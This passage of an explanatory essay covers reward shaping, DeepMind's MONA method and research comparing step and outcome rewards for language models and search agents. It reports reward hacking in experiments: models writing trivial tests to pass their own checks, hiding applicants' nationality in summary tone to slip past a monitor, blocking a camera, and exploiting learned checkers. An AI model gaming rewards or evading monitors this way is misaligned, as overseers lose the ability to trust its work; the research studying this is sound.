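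An error in V does harm only if it changes which step gets the highest reward. In the first task, the system would still look first if the overseer valued having the records at anything above 2, instead of 4. In the second task, the system makes the wrong choice if the overseer overrates the records by more than 0.5. A small error can cause only a small loss at any one step, but the losses can add up over hundreds of steps.

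### Reward shaping and the bicycle

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, has long used extra rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a learning program that had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning reward on every lap.

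Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The designer gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential measures closeness to the goal and γ is 1, the bicycle earns reward for approaching and loses the same amount for riding away, so a full circle earns nothing. Along any route, the extra rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. Adding them therefore doesn't change which behaviour is best, whatever potentials the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form may make worse behaviour look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards.

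Their theorem covers agents that count later reward, but not short-horizon systems. Suppose that in the second task the potential is 1.2 once the system has the records and 0 otherwise. An agent that counts later reward gets 1.2 for looking first and then 1.5 − 1.2 for its answer, a total of 1.5, so it still prefers to answer now. The short-horizon system ignores the later deduction, so it compares 1.2 with 1 and looks first.

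For a short-horizon system, the potentials have to be accurate. If Φ is the true value V, the reward for a step becomes r + γ·V(s′) − V(s). V(s) is the same for every step the system could take from s, so the system makes the same choice as under the general rule.

A short horizon would have kept the bicycle from going in circles, because riding away from the goal brought no immediate reward and was useful only for approaching it again. But a short-horizon rider with the same rewards would also have no reason to back out of a dead end.

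### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Lindner among them, turned this idea into a training method in January 2025 and called it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to choose, at each step, the action with the largest sum

r_I + r_A

r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is the approval reward. This has the same form as the general rule, with the overseer's judgement in place of the true value. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones. The idea draws on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on approval.

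Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this method. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible behaviour, the greedy choice is optimal. If it equals the value of the next state when a human expert takes over from there, the system does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation could only match the expert. Both results assume perfect training and measure success by the reward the designer wrote down, which may not be what the designer wanted.

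### Three comparisons with ordinary training

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments they built to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. In the main comparison, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in horizon.

**Writing code and its tests.** Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers prompted the model to program badly because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

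After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It did very well on its own tests and badly on a separate set that it never saw. The MONA model did worse on its own tests but better on the separate set, and its program for the sorting problem sorted the list. Each method had ten training runs.

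The same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality, Welsh or English, always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The model scored 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4.

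Ordinary training produced scores above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described these finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and its score did not change when the nationality did.

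In a toy grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could score with both boxes. Long-horizon agents learned to block the camera, while the one-step MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. Without any approval reward, agents needed a longer horizon to manage the task at all, a drawback that the two-step example predicts. In another run, the researchers applied MONA training to an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so.

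The two language-model tests are better evidence about short horizons than about approval. In the loan task, the reward for the first step penalised mentions of nationality but did nothing to encourage a useful summary. Lindner guessed that the summaries were useful anyway because the applications contained only five to ten facts, which the model could easily repeat. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the results barely changed. In the coding task, Lindner thought the rater probably favoured thorough tests without being told to, and the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

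So the language model was already inclined to prepare sensibly, and neither test shows that approval can teach a model to prepare when it otherwise wouldn't. The grid world does show this, but the researchers calculated its approval from an agent that had already solved the task in the intended way. When they added random errors to the approval, one-step agents did the task less reliably. Lengthening the horizon somewhat made up for this without causing reward hacking.

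### Approval that depends on results

MONA works only if the overseer approves each step based on what they expect it to lead to, not on what happened afterward. The overseer can think for a long time, commission research or ask the system to explain itself. But if the overseer waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly, the training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between these extremes. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer judges whether the step would be useful to the system, but the step must still make sense to the overseer. Both approaches are fairly safe. An overseer could also rely on a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score without saying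 why.

In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on an outcome. They gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as approval. Although the horizon was still a single step, the trained model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the untrained copy responded to tone.

An overseer could make a similar mistake just by thinking ahead. Filan takes this objection from a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. If an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, the overseer may approve because they imagine the finished book selling well, without seeing that it will sell because it is skilful propaganda. Filan argues that an overseer is safe if they don't foresee the good result, or if they foresee it and see what is wrong with it. The danger is that they foresee the result but not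 how the system will reach it. For example, if a system proposed setting up a company to pursue some goal, the overseer might foresee that the company would succeed but not that it would cheat.

Lindner accepted that this could happen but thought such cases unusual, and said the team had no general answer for how to design approval. His main reply was that training doesn't push a system towards such plans unless their first steps already look good to the overseer. This argument seems right for a system that starts with ordinary habits and finds new behaviour by trial and error, but it is weaker for one that already plans ahead and can work out what the overseer will like.

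MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are easier to spot and do less damage, because one step offers fewer ways to mislead an overseer and the designer can keep steps small. They also say MONA does not guarantee that longer hacks won't occur, since a harmful plan might happen to look best at every step.

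### What the system gives up

A MONA system will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. This is an advantage if the measure is flawed but a loss if it is sound. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Human overseers would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a MONA version would have had trouble learning it.

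Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is less of a problem for MONA than it seems. Commentators found the move strange but came to see its point, and Lee Sedol took it seriously as soon as he saw it. Other discoveries by Go programs make sense to people only after about ten more moves, which is still a small part of a 200-move game. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to do it. He expects systems trained on approval to become much more capable than their overseers, because judging an idea is easier than having it, and he often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of.

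How much a designer gives up also depends on the length of a step. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible without giving the system time to do irreversible harm, so an overseer might judge an hour of an AI system's research rather than a day. A longer horizon generally raises both reward and the risk of hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which a one-step system earns 91 and a two-step system earns −91, because a path that looks good for two steps ends badly.

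MONA's designers intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for present systems, where developers can still mostly detect and fix reward hacking.

### A small follow-up

The MONA team has moved on to other work. They had first tried more realistic tasks, but training language models over many steps was too difficult at the time. In June 2025 Lindner still named realistic tests as the follow-up he most wanted to see.

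In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, used the camera world to test what happens when the approval has to be learned. He trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour, one to predict whether a step would lead to the intended result and one to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The table compares his best run with results the DeepMind team had released.

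| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns confirm what the released data contain, but they aren't a new replication. The third is hard to interpret because an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to block a camera, so the absence of hacking may only reflect its incompetence. Heath acknowledges this, and adds that most settings were run only once and that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hack. For now, the clean result in the camera world depends on approval that nobody would have in a real task.

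### Paying for a kind of action or for a judgement

A designer who wants a short-horizon system to prepare can give a fixed reward for a kind of action, such as 1.2 for every look-up. Under approval-based rewards, the reward for each look-up depends on how the overseer judges it in that situation.

A fixed bonus and an approval-based reward differ most when the system can repeat the action. Suppose the customer-service system has ten steps, and answering always earns a reward of 1. With a fixed bonus of 1.2 per look-up, it looks something up ten times and never answers. With an approval-based reward, the overseer sees after the first look-up that another would add nothing and stops rewarding look-ups, so the system answers.

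Fixed rewards have the advantage of needing no overseer, whereas Lindner expects good approval to take a lot of resources to produce. A system also can't raise a count of look-ups through persuasion. When it is rewarded for approval, it earns more by making its step look useful, whether or not it is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that letting the system explain its step before the overseer judges it can make single-step hacking more likely.

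In their coding task, the reward combined the rater's judgement of the tests with a fixed deduction for every character of code. The deduction helped to stop the model from writing programs that just listed the expected answers, since those programs are long. A fixed rule was enough there because extra length was nearly always a bad sign. But looking things up is sometimes very useful and sometimes useless, so assigning it a fixed value will often be wrong.

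An overseer can also approve the wrong step, but gets to judge again at the next one. One reader of the blog post doubted that a computer-using system trained this way would get anything done. Shah replied with the example of a system booking a restaurant table, whose overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu. At the next step the overseer sees the menu page and approves going back, so the mistake wastes only two clicks. But an overseer who carelessly approves deleting the only copy of a file can't undo that at the next step.

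## Step rewards and outcome rewards for language models

Developers of language models face much the same choice as the schools. When a model works through a maths problem in six steps, they can reward each sound step or only the right answer. In the most common kind of training, the model writes several attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes every word of the better attempts more likely.

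Unlike in MONA, a reward at the end of an attempt therefore still counts for the steps at the beginning. Step rewards give these models extra guidance without making them short-sighted. The models most resemble a patient student who earns money for exercises as well as for the test. Most of the experiments test whether such a model learns more with extra reward along the way than with the final reward alone. Only one training method, in the oldest experiment, was short-sighted.

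### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with 1,319 held back for testing. They counted wrong final answers and right answers reached through wrong reasoning. Only people could judge the reasoning, so raters read 200 correctly answered problems per model and looked for false steps.

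In one such case, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

Some models learned by copying full solutions written by people, which teaches every step. Others saw only five written solutions, as examples in their instructions, then wrote 96 attempts at each problem and trained on those that reached the right number. Uesato and colleagues also trained checkers, models that score another model's work. The outcome checker learned only from whether final answers were right, and the step checker learned from people's judgements of each step.

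| How the model learned | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying, with the outcome checker choosing among attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for right answers, with the outcome checker choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the outcome checker | 13.8% | 5.5% |
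| Copying, then reward from the outcome checker | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then reward from the step checker, one step at a time | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the model's final answer was its most common answer among 96 attempts. In the other rows, a checker helped choose the final answer.

Rewarding only right answers produced about as many right answers as training the model to copy whole solutions. It took far less human work, since an answer is a single number, but it led to more wrong reasoning. How much more is uncertain, because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent rate of wrong reasoning is the average of 7.9 percent, which counts only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7 percent, which counts mistakes that either saw.

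The outcome checker closed most of the gap, even for models that hadn't been trained to imitate written solutions. It was never shown which steps were sound, yet its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour might be rewarded more often. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might do well by manipulating them.

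The last row shows the short-sighted method. The model wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the step checker rated highest, and continued from there, so nothing later in the solution affected the choice. It did about as well as the model rewarded for whole solutions by the outcome checker. This is encouraging for short-horizon training, but the model had already learned to set out a solution by copying people, so it was already inclined to prepare sensibly, as in MONA's language-model tests. In early trials, choosing the best version of each step at test time also made final answers 1 to 2 percentage points worse than choosing the best whole solution.

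### Checkers that mark every step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI concentrated on the checkers in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The problems came from MATH, a much harder set than GSM8K. The step checker estimated the chance that each step was right and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution.

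Lightman and colleagues then had one fixed model write many solutions to each of 500 test problems and used a checker to pick one. The step checker picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time. It beat the outcome checker however many solutions there were to choose from, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the step checker was right 72.9 percent of the time, against 63.8 percent for the outcome checker and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

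The two checkers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison alone couldn't show which kind of label was better. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step checker replaced the human markers and gave the same solutions both step and outcome labels. Smaller checkers trained on the step labels did better than those trained on the outcome labels at every amount of data.

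In these experiments, a step label contained only a little more information than an outcome label. For a correct solution, both mean that every step is right. For a wrong one, the step label also shows where the first mistake is, and the markers' labels for later steps weren't used. Checkers seem to learn more when they are shown where the mistake is, as a child does when a teacher circles the line where a sum went wrong instead of writing only the total mark.

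Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between step and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and roughly eighty times as many step labels, any of which might explain the different results.

However, Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the checker. A fixed model may sometimes get a wrong solution past a checker by luck, but a model that earns reward from the checker can learn how to do it, much as a pupil who takes the same easy quiz every week can work out how to pass without reading the book.

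### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly without step rewards. In its main training by reward, a set of fixed rules checked whether the answer was right and in the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, reports that the team tried step checkers early on and dropped them for three reasons:

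- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step in the middle is correct.
- A model that learns from a checker's rewards will learn to exploit the checker, which then needs retraining.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a similar reason for avoiding learned checkers altogether. It reports that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training goes on, and that training by reward alone remains unsolved for tasks without a reliable way to score the result.

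Schools have faced the same difficulties, such as deciding what to count as a unit of practice in India and judging the value of English books in Dallas.

Other teams have had trouble similar to DeepSeek's. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided reasoning into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. It scored the steps with a model acting as judge, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped on either of the two datasets or at any of the three model sizes. A scoring method that seemed plausible for linear algebra was no use for logic puzzles.

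One way researchers have tried to get around these difficulties is to calculate a step's value from what happens after it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, in which a model finishes a partial solution many times and the latest step's reward is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75. This estimates V, the value of the position the step leads to, without human marking. A later method, PRIME, also gets its step rewards from final answers, and keeps updating the checker while the model learns.

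With these rewards, any flaw in the final measure affects every step. This does little harm in maths, where the answer is either right or wrong, but in MONA's loan task, approval based on outcomes brought the reward hack back.

Another approach is to check the steps with rules. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its reasoning in a fixed format, and a program extracts each claim and tests it against known rules or a solver. This leaves no judge for the model to fool, but the method works only where someone has already written the rules. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that learned checkers are risky as the main source of reward because they learn from imperfect labels, and a model in training can exploit their systematic errors.

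According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend hiding a model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning, from the automated graders that help set its reward. This is meant to keep the model from learning to evade monitors that check the reasoning for misbehaviour.

### Step rewards for a small model

The clearest recent comparison favours step rewards, though it used a model that is tiny by current standards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the written solution, less a penalty for very long answers. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They tested each reward alone and three mixtures of the two.

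| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Sound reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half steps, half outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards raised the share of right answers by 10 percentage points compared with outcome rewards. One might expect this of a weak model, which rarely reaches the right answer and so seldom earns an outcome reward to learn from. Palandye and colleagues trained all the models for the same fairly short time, so the outcome-only model might have caught up with more training. Step rewards also needed a full written solution to every problem.

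In the table, the outcome-only model reasoned soundly on about 18 of the 45 problems and the steps-only model on about 10, contrary to the abstract's claim that step rewards led to sounder reasoning. Chance could just about explain the difference. The steps-only model's answers also differed more in length from the written solutions, and a smaller share of its steps matched them (64 percent against 77), even though it was rewarded for matching them. It seems to have written long answers that repeated or contradicted themselves before arriving at the right number. Uesato and colleagues had found the opposite, with step-by-step teaching improving the reasoning more than the answers.

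The model trained on step rewards mixed with a small outcome reward kept most of the gain in right answers and had the soundest reasoning of the four models checked. The check covered 45 problems, so any conclusion about reasoning is tentative, but the result is a reason not to drop the outcome reward entirely.

### Rewarding a search

Looking something up resembles a student's reading more than writing a line of algebra does, because it brings in information the model didn't have. A search agent is a language model that answers a question by querying a search engine, reading the results and searching again if necessary. Its developer can reward only the answer or also reward useful searches.

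In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a small reward when the agent's final answer was wrong but the right one had appeared in a page it found. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for finding the evidence a question needed. Both studies kept the outcome reward throughout. The table shows average final-answer scores on seven sets of questions. PPO and GRPO are two common training methods. Scores in the first four rows aren't comparable with those in the last two, because Jin and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct and Huang and colleagues gave partial credit.

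| | Without search reward | With search reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, reward spread over the whole attempt | 51.3 | 52.6 |
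| Huang and colleagues, reward for the search that found the evidence | 51.3 | 54.3 |

In the trial by Jin and colleagues, the search reward made final answers worse in three of four comparisons, and larger rewards did more damage. They conclude that agents already learn to search well from the outcome reward. The design of the search reward may also have mattered. Agents could earn it only if they found the answer and then got the question wrong. This narrowed the difference in reward between wrong and right answers, and so weakened the incentive to use what they had found.

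Jin and colleagues had more success with a reward for writing queries in the required format. It raised the smaller model's average score from 30.3 to 38.9 when the model was trained with PPO and had no earlier training in following instructions. A badly formatted query never reaches the search engine, so the model had to learn the format before it could benefit from searching. For models that already followed instructions, the same reward helped in some runs and hurt in others.

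An outcome reward can also teach an agent whether searching is useful. In another experiment, an agent trained with an outcome reward and a search engine that returned random pages learned to stop searching. A fixed reward per search would have given it a reason to continue.

### More evidence and better answers

Huang and colleagues built their training questions from known facts, so they could tell which passages each question required. One question is which dynasty the father of a twelfth-century Burmese king belonged to. The agent has to find the king, his father and the father's dynasty, and finding two of the three earns two-thirds of the credit. Only new evidence counts, so the agent can't earn more by repeating a search, whereas the bicycle program could earn more by riding in circles.

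The reward helped most when it went to the words of the query that found the evidence. When the researchers shuffled the credit among different attempts at the same question, so that it often went to the wrong search, the average score fell from 54.3 to 52.2, still slightly above the 51.3 for outcome reward alone. Withholding credit for a fact until the agent had also found the facts leading to it delayed the reward for useful searches and reduced the score from 54.3 to 53.0.

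On 1,200 other questions, the agent with the search reward found 32.0 percent of the required evidence on average, against 27.5 percent for the agent without it, while making only slightly more searches (2.55 per question against 2.45). Its final answers were also better. But when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, the one with the search reward didn't answer consistently better, so there was little sign that it had become better at using evidence.

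This is a better result than in the Massachusetts summer reading trial, where comprehension didn't improve. But the gain of 3.1 points is modest, and it may shrink on new questions because Huang and colleagues used the same seven question sets while developing the method. A developer also couldn't easily use this reward for ordinary questions, because nobody has listed the evidence needed to answer them.

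Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, report a larger advantage for step rewards. To reward a step, they simulated many ways of finishing from it and averaged their scores. Each score was the quality of the answer multiplied by α, a number no greater than 1, once for every step taken. With an α of 0.9, a right answer in three steps scores 0.73 and one in five steps scores 0.59, so the method favours answers reached in fewer steps. Their model beat Search-R1, an agent trained on final answers, after learning from about 4,600 questions, compared with 90,000 for Search-R1.

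The two models' training differed in more than the reward. Zhang and colleagues' model learned to prefer or avoid steps written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, while Search-R1 learned from its own attempts. Some of the advantage could come from training on a stronger model's output.

Other researchers have tried to reward the information a search brings in rather than particular passages. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search according to how much the pages it finds raise the model's confidence in the right answer, compared with random pages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes StepSearch, which rewards new information and penalizes repetition. Both methods match the reward to a search's value more closely than a fixed reward per search does, but the reward in IG-Search can be calculated only if the developer already knows the answer.

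### When only the rewarded act improves

A poorly chosen step reward can increase the behavior it rewards while making overall performance worse. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model learned to use chemistry software. One version of the reward counted how many of the necessary software calls the model made but did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model made 98 percent of the necessary calls, but it made about 18 calls per question when it needed about 3, and in 97 percent of cases it ran out of calls before giving an answer. When the reward also penalized unnecessary calls, the model made almost exactly the right number and always finished.

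The chemistry model was trained on its whole attempt, and it failed because the total it was maximising included nothing for answering the question. A longer horizon can't fix that. The failure looks like that of the customer-service system, which earned 1.2 for every look-up and never answered, but that system was short-sighted.

*S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to reason about scientific images, at first made the opposite mistake. It gave a perfect tool-use score to attempts that used no tools, and the model stopped using them. *S1-VL* then added a bonus for using at least one tool and reduced the score for using more than one, which ended the problem. The bonus changed the behaviour it rewarded, but that doesn't by itself make the answers better.

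Even when rewards are designed more carefully, an agent can still collect them by going through the motions. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this sort of failure in research agents "tool-call hacking". *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) used a model as judge to reward good working habits, such as testing a repair and trying again, and found that an agent could satisfy the judge with superficial versions of these steps. It then added automatic checks that subtract reward for repeated or pointless commands but never add any.

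*OpenReward* (2025) describes a different safeguard, for a model that looks things up before judging long answers. The model earns reward for using tools only if its final judgement is right. Without this condition it searched too much, and when rewarded only for the final judgement it searched too little. A school could similarly pay children for reading books only if they also passed the reading test. The condition suits a model trained on its whole attempt, but it would defeat the purpose of MONA, because the reward for a search would again depend on the outcome.
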